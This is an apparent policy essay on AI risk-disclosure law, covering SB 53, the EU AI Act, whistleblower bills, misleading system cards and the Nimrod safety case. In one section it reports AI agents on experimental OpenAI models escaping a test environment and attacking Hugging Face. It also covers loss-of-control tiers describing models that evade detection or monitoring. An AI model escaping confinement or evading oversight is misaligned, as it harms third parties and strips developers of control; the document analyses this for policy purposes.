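1 − 0.90 × 0.98^4 ≈ 17%

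The invented figures apply only if people decide independently. In practice, each might wait for somebody else to speak, which would lower both results. Either way, a lack of complaints from a company's employees should give a reader little reassurance.

Critics also object to the limits on which dangers covered employees can report. Luskin (2025) argues in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* that the law's threshold for a catastrophic risk is arbitrary and too difficult to prove. New York's general law covers a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, with no minimum number of victims. An employee who expects a model to cause a serious but smaller disaster would therefore be better protected in New York.

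SB 53 lets covered employees report a danger from a catastrophic risk before anyone is harmed, because the law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk. They need reasonable cause to believe in the danger, but they don't have to prove that the disaster would happen. A common criticism of the law is therefore overstated. The San Francisco Public Press concluded that SB 53 offers less protection before harm occurs than the laws for aviation, cars and railways, and its comparison table describes people who report before harm as "not protected". Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident do require actual harm, but the law uses those definitions to determine which employees are covered.

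Sunny Gandhi of Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, defended the narrower scope as a balance. Gandhi told the San Francisco Public Press that if too many people have the protections, more of them might use them unfairly against companies, which also want to protect their trade secrets. Wiener called the law "a very bold new step" because it covers some safety practices that may be legal.

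Wiener has a point about California's general law, which protects only reports of violations. The argument about trade secrets is weaker. SB 53 protects disclosures to officials and inside the company, and officials must strongly consider trade secrets before passing a report on. Letting a contractor tell the Attorney General about a withheld test would create a much smaller risk of leaks than letting them tell a newspaper. Unfounded reports would still take up companies' time and money, but the reasonable-cause requirement already denies protection to the worst of them.

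The penalty for retaliation is also small. LawAI puts the maximum state fine at $10,000 per violation, or 0.002% of the $500 million revenue threshold for a "large" developer. A lawsuit by the employee could cost the company more. But Luskin complains that SB 53 doesn't spell out back pay or compensatory damages, and that it allows agreements that send disputes to private arbitration.

### Equity and a disputed dismissal

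Many AI employees stand to lose more in equity than in salary if they speak out. In 2024 the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong agreement not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking for a "right to warn" about AI dangers, many of which were not illegal.

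*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a newer case, in which OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said her concerns had nothing to do with the dismissal and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but even if the company is right, the firing may discourage other employees from raising concerns.

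Although the case did not concern a risk document, it illustrates why the burden of proof matters, because the timing alone is consistent with both accounts. SB 53's special rules might not have helped her, since risks to children from a chatbot don't normally meet its definition of catastrophic risk.

Non-disclosure agreements can silence employees even when no court would enforce them. Sayidali and colleagues cite a March report by the Government Accountability Office, which found that broad non-disclosure agreements discourage reporting because employees don't know that the agreements are unenforceable. US securities regulators therefore treat imposing such an agreement as a violation in itself, and one of their cases in fiscal year 2024 ended in an $18 million penalty. SB 53 similarly forbids developers to enter into contracts that prevent covered employees from making protected reports,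 and it requires developers to tell those employees about their rights.

### Proposals in Congress

The leading U.S. federal proposal is the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which Republican Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 with senators from both parties. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors throughout the AI industry, and let them report to members of Congress as well as regulators. An employee who won a retaliation case would get their job back, along with double back pay and compensation. The company could not use a contract to remove these rights or force the dispute into arbitration first.

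The bill went to a Senate committee the day Grassley introduced it, and Legisletter's tracking page, *S. 1792*, listed no further action as of June 2026. That month, Grassley and Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly identical terms as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues considered the amendment the best chance of a vote.

As drafted, the Grassley bill does not clearly protect employees who report misleading risk documents. It covers reports of violations of federal law and of any "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger from AI. The engineer is reporting a breach of SB 53, a state law. Unless the company had also broken a federal law, the engineer would have to argue that the model was dangerous and that the company had responded badly. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues,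 2026) recommends adding state AI laws and deleting the words about an appropriate response, which it argues would let a company cite any cosmetic measure as a defence.

Gitau and colleagues also want the bill to cover people who work for outside evaluators. One of these researchers might run five tests on a model and then find that the system card reports only the best result. The evaluator may be an unpaid partner of the developer, in which case the bill doesn't count the developer as the researcher's employer. Their proposal would protect anyone to whom a developer has given non-public access under a written agreement. The developer could still decline to invite the evaluator back, and the reason might be hard to prove.

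Other federal bills have been less consistent about protecting whistleblowers. The draft Great American AI Act included protections for them, but ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticised the FRONTIER Act, which followed in July 2026, for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Congress had three serious frontier AI bills before it by 4 December, including a revised FRONTIER Act. None of the three would override stronger state laws, so California's whistleblower protections could remain in force if any of them passed.

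### Evidence from corporate fraud

Research on company fraud suggests that employees find fraud that official checkers miss. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees revealed 17% of them, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the Securities and Exchange Commission, the main US financial regulator. Journalists, industry regulators and others revealed most of the rest.

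Money seems to affect whether employees report fraud. In health care, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. Health care companies do a lot of business with the US government, which pays whistleblowers a share of what it recovers from fraud against it. In *The Urgent Case for the AI Whistleblower Protections*, the law firm Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto calculates that whistleblower tips led to about 70% of the civil fraud money the government recovered from 1987 to 2023, or nearly $53 billion. The firm represents whistleblowers and supports the Grassley bill, so it has an interest in the figure. Neither SB 53 nor the Grassley bill offers a reward, and an AI employee whose wealth is mostly company shares may lose money by reporting, even without retaliation.

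Internal reports may be useful too. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, found that companies whose staff used internal reporting systems more tended to face fewer lawsuits later. A one-standard-deviation increase in use was associated with about 7% fewer pending lawsuits and about 20% less paid in settlements over three years. Better-run companies may attract more reports, so this doesn't establish that the reports prevented the lawsuits. Still, directors of an AI company have reason to worry if the quarterly summary of internal reports is always empty.

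The fraud studies have serious limits as a guide to AI. They cover only frauds that were discovered, so they can't show how many employees knew about a fraud and kept quiet. An investigator can also check a suspicious invoice against bank records, whereas honest experts may disagree about whether a system card's conclusion is too confident, so an employee who objects to a softened conclusion will often have a weak case. The engineer with the missing test has a stronger one, because the logs record the first run and its score. If the developer had also registered its test plan in advance, the engineer could show that it had meant the first run to count.

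## What happens when a risk document is false, incomplete or redacted?

If the engineer's report about the missing test score reached California's Attorney General, officials would have to decide whether the company's published sentence broke the law. SB 53 forbids false and misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the European Commission can fine a company that gives it incorrect information. Both regimes are less effective against omissions, because a developer that promises and reports little has few chances to say anything false. The main public dispute under SB 53 concerns risk ratings that OpenAI allegedly left out.

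### What SB 53 forbids

The text adopted by the California Legislature bars frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. It also bars large developers from making such a statement about whether they are following their own frameworks. Neither ban is limited to official documents, so both seem to cover blog posts and interviews as well as system cards.

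A developer escapes these bans if its statement was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. A safety team that sincerely believed the result of a careless test would meet only the first condition.

Large developers must also comply with their frameworks, and breaking one is a violation even if the company says nothing false about it. Each of these violations carries a penalty of up to $1 million, depending on severity, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. A customer who relied on a false report has to persuade the Attorney General to act or find a claim under another law. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, late amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million and added the exception for good faith.

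SB 53's penalty clause covers only large developers. The law also prohibits a start-up with a very capable model and little revenue from misleading the public about catastrophic risk, but it sets no fine for doing so. The Attorney General might still be able to use the state's general unfair competition law, because the duties in SB 53 add to those in other laws.

### Which misleading statements does the ban reach?

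In the engineer's example, the model scored 23 and then 16, against a limit of 20. The company published only the 16 and wrote that "the model stayed below our limit in testing".

That sentence probably violates the ban, because it covers testing in general and one test went over the limit. A buyer or an official would care about the difference, which should make it material. The company's best defence is that the first run was faulty. It could fairly argue that the sentence was honest and reasonable if it had found and recorded a bug before publication, but not if it just preferred the lower score.

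The company could have been more careful and written the literally true sentence, "In our final test, the model completed 16 of 50 break-ins." In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that investors can use a central anti-fraud rule in securities law against half-truths, statements that mislead because of what they leave out, but not against pure silence. A California court might read SB 53 in the same way. The sentence about the final test could then be a half-truth, because many readers would assume that earlier tests had gone similarly. If the card never mentioned hacking, the company would have made no misleading statement, though it might have broken its separate duty to summarise its assessments.

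No court seems to have interpreted the ban yet, so the following answers are only likely ones:

| What the developer publishes | Likely position under SB 53 |
|---|---|
| "No test exceeded our limit", when one did | Violation, unless the mistake was honest and reasonable |
| Only the lower of two scores, presented as the result | Probably misleading |
| A true score from a weak test, and the conclusion that the model cannot break into networks | Misleading if the developer knew the test was weak; protected if it reasonably trusted the test |
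| A true score from a weak test, and no conclusion | Probably no violation |
| "Threshold not met", under a threshold the developer has just loosened | Possibly misleading until it publishes the new wording, accurate afterwards |
| "Our safeguards are among the best in the industry" | Probably too vague to be material |
| Nothing about the model's ability to manipulate voters | No violation, because this is outside the law's definition of catastrophic risk |

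The ban therefore works best against selective reporting and overstated conclusions. It is much less effective against weak elicitation, because a team that never tried hard may honestly not know what it missed. The requirement that a statement be reasonable helps a little, since a company that ignored well-known elicitation methods would struggle to show that its confidence was reasonable.

Errors discovered after publication are also difficult to handle. When Anthropic published its February 2026 rating for biological weapons, the filters were off on its contractor platforms. If nobody involved in the report knew this, the company made the statement in good faith, and whether the statement was reasonable depends on how carefully staff had checked. Repeating the rating after finding the lapse would have been a new statement without the same protection. But SB 53 does not expressly require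 a developer to correct an old statement after learning that it was wrong. Anthropic revised its rating publicly, but a company could instead leave an old rating online and stop mentioning it.

### Is $1 million enough?

Suppose an honest report would delay a release by two weeks and cost the developer $20 million. The developer thinks there is a 10% chance that the Attorney General would discover a misleading report and win the case. The expected penalty is then at most:

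0.10 × $1 million = $100,000

The penalty would have to be $200 million ($20 million / 0.10) to remove the profit from misleading people. The original maximum of $10 million would also have been far too low.

SB 53 does not define what counts as one violation. A court might count each misleading sentence, model or document separately, but the developer in this example would need 200 violations, each fined at the maximum, before the calculation came out differently. Large companies probably worry more about bad publicity, lost customers and investor lawsuits than about the fine. These can be expensive, and a finding by the Attorney General would make all three more likely, so a violation would cost more than the fine alone. The fine is still a weak deterrent for a company that expects not to get caught.

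### Redaction

A developer may redact a document it publishes under SB 53 when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with federal or state law. The developer must describe the character of the redaction and justify it, as far as the reasons for secrecy allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

Trade secrecy is probably the easiest reason for redaction to abuse, because a company can plausibly apply the term to many details of how it tests its models. SB 53 doesn't require the company to send anyone the unredacted version, so no official routinely checks whether a redaction was necessary. The company must keep that version for five years, which preserves the evidence if the Attorney General investigates, but some dangers may take longer to appear.

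A note such as "Redacted: trade secret" gives readers almost nothing to go on. This invented note would be much better:

> We removed two paragraphs about the laboratory steps the model helped with most, because they could assist someone trying to make a weapon. The missing text does not weaken our conclusion.

SB 53 doesn't require the last sentence, but it is the most useful part because it commits the developer to a statement about the hidden evidence, and the Attorney General can sue if that statement is false. Without it, the developer has only left something out. A legislature could require the sentence for every redaction with very little burden on honest companies.

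The redaction rule does not apply to results that a developer leaves out of a summary. It covers only documents that a developer publishes to comply with SB 53, so it probably did not apply to Anthropic's redactions of METR's evidence, which appeared in METR's own assessment.

Under the EU Code, the AI Office receives an almost unredacted report and the public receives at most a summary. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026. It is the framework that California's SB 53 requires, but in Europe it is the public summary of a longer Safety and Security Framework.

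The European arrangement makes misleading redactions easier to catch, because an official who has both texts can check whether the public one is more reassuring, as METR did with the two versions of Anthropic's August report. California's arrangement is better for outside researchers, who can at least see where a developer has removed something and ask why.

### OpenAI's missing risk tiers

The first public accusation under SB 53 came about six weeks after the law took effect. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, had accused OpenAI of breaking its safety commitments when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had rated the model "high" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework, its long-standing policy for release decisions. Midas argued that this rating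 required safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had not put them in place.

OpenAI replied that the extra safeguards were required only if the model could also work independently for long periods, and that it believed the model could not. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex. It also acknowledged that it had no definitive test of such autonomy and relied on substitutes. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which had co-sponsored SB 53, did not find the wording ambiguous. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

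In May, OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework. It names four categories of risk and describes three tiers of danger for all but one of them:

| Category | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Help on a par with public resources, or with known methods of attack | Removes bottlenecks for small groups, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many critical systems without human help |
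| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Little advantage over a search engine, or minor help to experts | Meaningful help for a novice making a known biological or chemical threat | Enables an expert to create a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the whole process itself |
| Loss of control | Does complex tasks below expert level; deceives only in narrow, heavily prompted cases | Matches an expert and can reliably evade many kinds of detection | Surpasses the best experts, and monitoring can't rule out that it is evading control |
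| Harmful manipulation | None | None | None |

In September, Midas accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 at least three times that year. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI had released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September without assigning any of them a tier. The system cards had no sections for the four categories. They did report results under the Preparedness Framework, including a "critical" rating for Astra in cybersecurity, the framework's highest level. But Midas said that the framework has no assessment for loss of control, so readers could not tell how OpenAI rated that danger.

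OpenAI told *Fortune* that it was "confident" it was complying with SB 53 and that it shared its findings through system cards and frameworks. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and said the Frontier Governance Framework explains how its practices align with regulatory requirements.

This reply is not very satisfying, because SB 53 requires OpenAI to follow the Frontier Governance Framework. A rating on another policy's scale may be informative, but it doesn't show that the company followed the framework.

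Midas's accusation is weaker for some categories. OpenAI could hardly assign a tier for harmful manipulation, because it had not defined any. It calls its approach to that risk exploratory and considers monitoring after release more useful than testing beforehand. Readers of the Astra card at least learned that OpenAI considered the model extremely capable at cyber offence.

The case is strongest on loss of control. OpenAI writes in its framework that it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from this risk, and that it reviews the tiers for each category when deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it did so for Astra, SB 53 required OpenAI to summarize the assessment and its result in the transparency report, and if it did not, it may have violated its framework.

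The text gives OpenAI some possible defences. OpenAI commits to using tiers only "where appropriate and practicable", and it warns that most of its loss-of-control tiers are exploratory. It also reserves the option to publish details "in other reporting" instead of a system card. A court might accept one of these defences, but they would be of little help to someone who read the three tiers in May and expected to learn in September which one applied.

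### The Hugging Face attack

The Attorney General's public investigation of OpenAI is separate from Midas's complaint about missing tiers. It began with an incident in July 2026, when AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it days later.

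One might expect such an event to be exactly what SB 53 requires developers to report. But Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that the state did not consider it reportable. The law's definition of a critical safety incident explains why:

| Critical safety incident under SB 53 | The Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|
| Someone accesses, changes or steals a frontier model's weights, and this results in death or injury | No known death or injury |
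| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | No known harm near the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion |
| A developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury | Loss of control, but no known death or injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to bring this out, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk | Arguable, because escaping through a software flaw may not count as deception |

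Deception is the only incident category that doesn't depend on actual harm, and it has three conditions that a company could dispute. According to the California Assembly's analysis, late amendments to the bill narrowed some incident categories to actual harm.

This gap could produce false reassurance. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Each of those cases would count towards the anonymised figures that the Office of Emergency Services must publish from 2027 only if it injured someone or met all the conditions on deception. An official report could truthfully record zero critical safety incidents, and many readers would take this to mean that developers had kept control of their models.

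Senator Wiener called choosing the narrower law over SB 1047 a mistake. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked the state to strengthen the law, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. One straightforward fix would be to require a report whenever a model escapes the environment its developer meant to confine it to and reaches someone else's system, even if no one is hurt. That would produce more reports, many of them minor, but 80 short reports would not overwhelm a state agency.

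The Attorney General did not need a reportable incident to investigate. At the end of September, his office subpoenaed OpenAI as part of a formal investigation of the attack and said it was monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The subpoena sought more detail on the security of OpenAI's models and the risks they pose, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*.

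In mid-November, California's Attorney General sued OpenAI. The complaint's title page cites the state's unfair competition law and a public nuisance statute. Much of the complaint alleges that OpenAI misled the public by saying it tested its models in secure environments under constant oversight, while it removed safeguards during experiments and missed signs that agents had already escaped. The state also accuses the company of failing to follow its own internal policies. No court has ruled on these allegations.

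The older laws give the state some advantages. It can ask a court to order changes in how OpenAI tests its models, whereas SB 53's penalty clause only lets it seek money. The older laws also don't require a statement to concern more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

The case also shows how hard it can be to get evidence from a developer. The state accuses OpenAI of answering its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). If that is right, a duty to keep unredacted files for five years helps only after a court forces the company to hand them over.

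### What the AI Office can do

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, acting through the AI Office, has been able to demand documents and information from companies that provide general-purpose AI models. It can also test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can then require the company to comply with the AI Act or reduce a serious risk and, if necessary, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

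Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the maximum fine is 3% of the company's worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher:

| Annual turnover | Maximum EU fine |
|---|---|
| €200 million | €15 million |
| €500 million | €15 million |
| €20 billion | €600 million |

A company with a turnover of €20 billion would have more reason not to mislead the regulator in the earlier example of a two-week delay. With the same 10% chance of being caught, its expected fine could reach €60 million, well above what it would gain. But the Commission must keep fines proportionate and might impose much less than the maximum for one misleading sentence.

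In Europe, the Commission can fine a company only if the company acted intentionally or negligently. In practice this may not differ much from California's exception, because a negligent statement is unlikely to be reasonable under the circumstances. Europe's rules are stricter about omissions, because the Commission can fine a company for an incomplete answer to a formal request for information, even if nothing in the answer is false.

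A Model Report that lacks detail is a less certain case, because falling short of the Code doesn't automatically breach the AI Act. The Commission would probably have to show that the company also failed its legal duty to assess and reduce systemic risks, or formally request the missing results and see what the company provides. The request seems easier, and could be quick if officials already know which test is missing.

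By early December 2026, the Commission did not appear to have announced any fines against providers of general-purpose models. Four months is a short time for an investigation, and officials may have obtained corrections privately, so a buyer can't yet take the absence of a fine as evidence that a company's report is sound.

### Do penalties reward vague promises?

Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, described SB 53 as a law that lets companies choose their own rules and then requires them to follow through. An obvious objection is that a sensible company will choose easy rules. Suppose one developer makes 20 precise promises in its framework and has a 5% chance of accidentally breaking each in a given year. Its rival makes four vague promises, and there is a 1% chance that a court would find any one of them broken. If the breaches are independent, the chance of at least one is:

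Precise framework: 1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%

Vague framework: 1 − 0.99^4 ≈ 4%

The developer with 20 promises is 16 times as likely to face an accusation, even though it may well be the safer of the two and its readers certainly know more about what it does.

Higher penalties encourage companies to be vague as well as accurate. At $1 million per violation, the maximum expected penalties are $1 million a year for the precise framework and $40,000 for the vague one. That difference would hardly matter to a large company, although bad publicity might. If the maximum rose to $100 million per violation, the difference would be $96 million a year, and the company's lawyers would start removing commitments from the framework.

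OpenAI's experience fits this objection but doesn't prove it. The company faced an accusation in February over a fairly specific safeguard, and the framework it published in May contains many reservations. For example, OpenAI "may" seek input from external experts, and it decides whether a model has reached a threshold through "a holistic judgment" of all the evidence. But a company that was honestly unsure how to measure loss of control might write the same thing, and the tiers for hacking and weapons are reasonably concrete.

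OpenAI's use of two documents is more troubling. OpenAI says that its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond current legal requirements. If only the Frontier Governance Framework counts under SB 53, OpenAI could break a promise in the Preparedness Framework without violating the duty to follow its framework. Falsely claiming to have kept the promise could still violate the ban on misleading statements. Readers may not realise that the two sets of promises have different legal force, so a short notice explaining this at the top of each document would help.

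The most direct remedy is to require minimum contents, so that a company can't avoid legal risk by leaving things out. A rule could require a developer to state the tier it assigned to every category in its framework, or to write "not assessed" and explain why. This would have prevented most of the argument over Astra. SB 53 already penalises a large developer that fails to publish a compliant document, so if the tier were required, the Attorney General would only have to show that it was missing, which is much easier than proving that a sentence was misleading.

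Courts could also discourage ambiguity by reading unclear promises against the company that wrote them, as they often do with contracts. A developer that wanted a narrow reading would then have to write it down before the release. The California Legislature instructed courts to interpret SB 53 liberally to achieve its purposes, which gives this approach some support. Developers could respond by promising even less, so the approach works best alongside minimum requirements for what the document must contain.

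The EU's AI Act provides a modest counterweight by requiring the Commission to take a company's commitments under a code of practice into account when setting a fine. A company that has promised more may therefore be fined less if something goes wrong.

Developers who correct honest mistakes need protection too. Suppose the company in the engineer's example overlooked the run with 23 successes and finds it three weeks after publishing its system card. Under SB 53, its original statement is protected only if the mistake was reasonable, and a correction would draw attention to a possible violation. The company's lawyers might well advise it to say nothing. The law could waive the penalty if a developer corrected the original document within, say, ten days of finding the error and before any official or journalist had asked about it.

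A waiver like this could encourage companies to publish careless reports and fix them later. To discourage this, the legislature could exclude from the waiver repeated errors of the same kind and errors that ordinary checks would have caught. The company would also have to show the old score beside the new one, so that anyone who had relied on 16 could see that the model had once scored 23.

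## Can more credible disclosure make false reassurance worse?

Templates, signatures, penalties and prompt corrections all give readers a reason to trust risk documents more. If trust in the documents rises faster than their accuracy, readers will be more overconfident than before, even though the documents have improved. Because this objection applies even to features that work as intended, it is more troubling than a complaint that some feature is ineffective.

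### How an improvement can widen the gap

As in the opening example, suppose that 80% of models are safe and that 95% of the safe ones get a reassuring report. So do 70% of unsafe models, but readers think the figure is 50%. Legislators then require a standard template and an outside signature. These catch a few weak tests, and the true false-pass rate falls to 60%. Readers see a respected name at the bottom of a tidy form and assume that only 10% of unsafe models could get through. Their confidence should be:

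0.76 / (0.76 + 0.20 × 0.60) ≈ 86%

Instead it is:

0.76 / (0.76 + 0.20 × 0.10) ≈ 97%

| For every 100 models, 20 of them unsafe | Before the reform | After |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe models that get a reassuring report | 14 | 12 |
| Number that readers expect | 10 | 2 |
| Warranted confidence | 84% | 86% |
| Actual confidence | 88% | 97% |
| Gap | 4 points | 11 points |

The reform reduced the number of unsafe models that pass by two, but the gap still almost tripled. Readers could have lowered their assumed rate from 50% to about 41% without widening the gap.

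Whether this causes harm depends on how readers act on their confidence. Suppose buyers take their own precautions, such as restricting what the model can access, unless they are at least 95% sure it is safe. These precautions prevent three-quarters of the harm an unsafe model would do. Before the reform, buyers keep the precautions, so the 14 unsafe models do as much harm as 3.5 unprotected ones. After the reform, buyers are confident enough to drop the precautions, and the 12 unsafe models do their full harm. If buyers drop their precautions, the reform reduces harm only if the true false-pass rate falls below 17.5%. But if their confidence had risen only to 94%, they would have kept their precautions and the reform would have reduced harm.

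These figures are invented, and they leave out what buyers save by dropping precautions on the 76 safe models. No one seems to have measured how much a template or signature changes the false-pass rate that readers assume. Readers could plausibly overreact, though, because anyone can see a signature, but only a specialist can judge how much the tests have improved.

### Auditing as a ritual

The worry that credible checks can falsely reassure predates AI. Michael Power's *The Audit Society* describes how auditing spread rapidly in Britain and North America from the early 1980s, moving beyond company accounts to medicine, teaching, technology and the environment. Power attributes this growth to political demands for accountability and control. An organisation can satisfy such demands by having an audit, whether or not the auditors find much, which is why the book's subtitle calls audits "rituals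 of verification".

Auditors can't watch everything an organisation does, so they often check its internal controls instead. They might confirm that a hospital has a procedure for reviewing surgical errors without asking whether its surgeons now make fewer of them. An AI evaluator could similarly confirm that a developer has a framework, has filled in every field of its template and has got the right executive's signature, even if the developer's biology test was too easy.

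Power's book makes an argument about institutions but doesn't measure how much unearned trust audits create, and a partly ceremonial audit can still catch errors. In *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, Power (2024) answers critics of the book's thesis with a model in which the audit trail, the record that lets others check an organisation's work, helps to shape the organisation itself. Applied to AI, this would mean that a safety team expecting an audit drifts from open-ended probing towards benchmarks, because they produce a tidy score rather than a pile of notes. The team's documents would become easier to check, but its testing would be less likely to find anything unexpected.

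### The Nimrod's safety case

On 2 September 2006, a British military reconnaissance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), an independent inquiry by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, examined the wider causes. Fuel had probably overflowed during air-to-air refuelling and reached a very hot pipe. Designers had introduced this danger in stages from about 1969.

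The Nimrod had a safety case, a document that was supposed to identify, assess and reduce any hazard that could cause a catastrophe. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, did the first two phases and a Ministry of Defence team did the third, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. BAE left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and the hazard from the hot pipe was both. The executive summary, reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, finds that BAE gave the misleading impression at handover meetings in 2004 that it had finished the task, and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards were still open. QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of BAE's reports. The ministry's team later classed the fire risk as "Tolerable".

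The Nimrod had both an independent sign-off and a record of unresolved hazards, but neither helped because the people responsible for checking BAE's reports did not read them properly.

In his speech *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) told nuclear engineers that military safety cases had become "positively dangerous" because they gave people a false sense of security. He complained that audits of these safety cases looked at process and not substance, much as Power would have predicted. A witness at the earlier inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash similarly said that railway auditors tended to "chase paper trails".

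The inquiry's executive summary supports the claim that the Nimrod's safety case was incompetent and that a competent one would have prevented the loss. MIT's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* goes further, describing the inquiry as having cited the use of safety cases as a major contributor to the accident. Haddon-Cave still calls safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly. The complacency also had an older source, since those involved widely assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of successful flying was "safe anyway". The Nimrod would probably have kept flying without a safety case too. The paperwork did harm mainly by wasting the best chance to find the fault and letting officials believe they had taken that chance.

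There is little research to add to the evidence from this one accident. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins point out in *Safety Cases* that very few studies have tested whether safety cases work. They consider some of the criticisms credible, including the risk of confirmation bias, in which people arguing that a system is safe overlook evidence that it isn't.

Several parts of the story carry over to AI. A Model Report under the EU Code is also a manufacturer's argument that the risks are acceptable. Developers may likewise assume that a new model is "safe anyway" because it resembles an old one that caused no disaster. But the danger in the story, as in Gujarat's factories, was easier to check than a hidden ability in a model, because an engineer could inspect the hot pipe.

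The main advantage of AI risk disclosures over the Nimrod safety case is that some are published. Hardly anyone at the Nimrod's home base knew that the safety case existed, so the crews and mechanics who understood the aircraft best could not correct it. Thousands of people can read a public system card and look for mistakes. A Model Report that only the AI Office sees is more like the Nimrod safety case, and finding its mistakes depends much more on whether officials read it.

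Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter, rename them "Risk Cases", and give the people who flew and maintained the aircraft a major role in them. He also endorsed advice from safety researchers at York University that the documents should argue that "the risks are controlled", not that "the system is safe". According to DE&S, the ministry's equipment and support organisation, the inquiry also led to an independent regulator, the Military Aviation Authority.

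### Grades that depend on company disclosures

Few buyers or voters will read a system card. They are more likely to see its contents in a ranking, a news story or a consultant's memo, any of which can make them seem more authoritative without adding evidence.

The July 2026 grades from the Future of Life Institute are a good example of how this could happen. Seven outside experts judged nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. They worked mainly from public material, such as system cards, research papers and news reports, plus a survey that five of the companies answered:

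| Company | Overall grade | Score (maximum 4.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 |

The institute acknowledges that this evidence is weak because companies control what they disclose and it cannot independently verify their claims. It has to assume that official reports are truthful, and it struggles to distinguish a company with poor safety practices from one that says little about good ones. For example, xAI fell from fourth place to seventh in the first edition for which it did not return the survey, and an outsider can't tell how much of the fall was due to the missing response.

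Openness also affects the overall score directly, because that score is the average of six areas and information sharing is one of them. Anthropic got a B+ there, worth 3.3 points. With a D, worth 1 point, its overall score would have dropped by about 0.38, from 2.66 to 2.28, the same as OpenAI's. Rewarding openness is reasonable, but a buyer who reads the overall grade as a measure of how safe the models are will give Anthropic too much credit. Disclosure can also lower a company's marks, since reviewers can only criticise the faults they know about.

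Readers can go further wrong if they count the same evidence several times. Suppose a buyer sees a favourable grade, article and memo about one model, all based on the same system card. The buyer believes that each would clear half of all unsafe models and 95% of safe ones, and treats them as independent. The buyer's confidence is then:

(0.80 × 0.95³) / (0.80 × 0.95³ + 0.20 × 0.50³) ≈ 96%

After the system card alone, the reader's confidence would have been 88%. The other two sources added no evidence, so if the true false-pass rate is 70%, warranted confidence is still 84%. This is one way readers could come to assume an unrealistically low false-pass rate without anyone misleading them.

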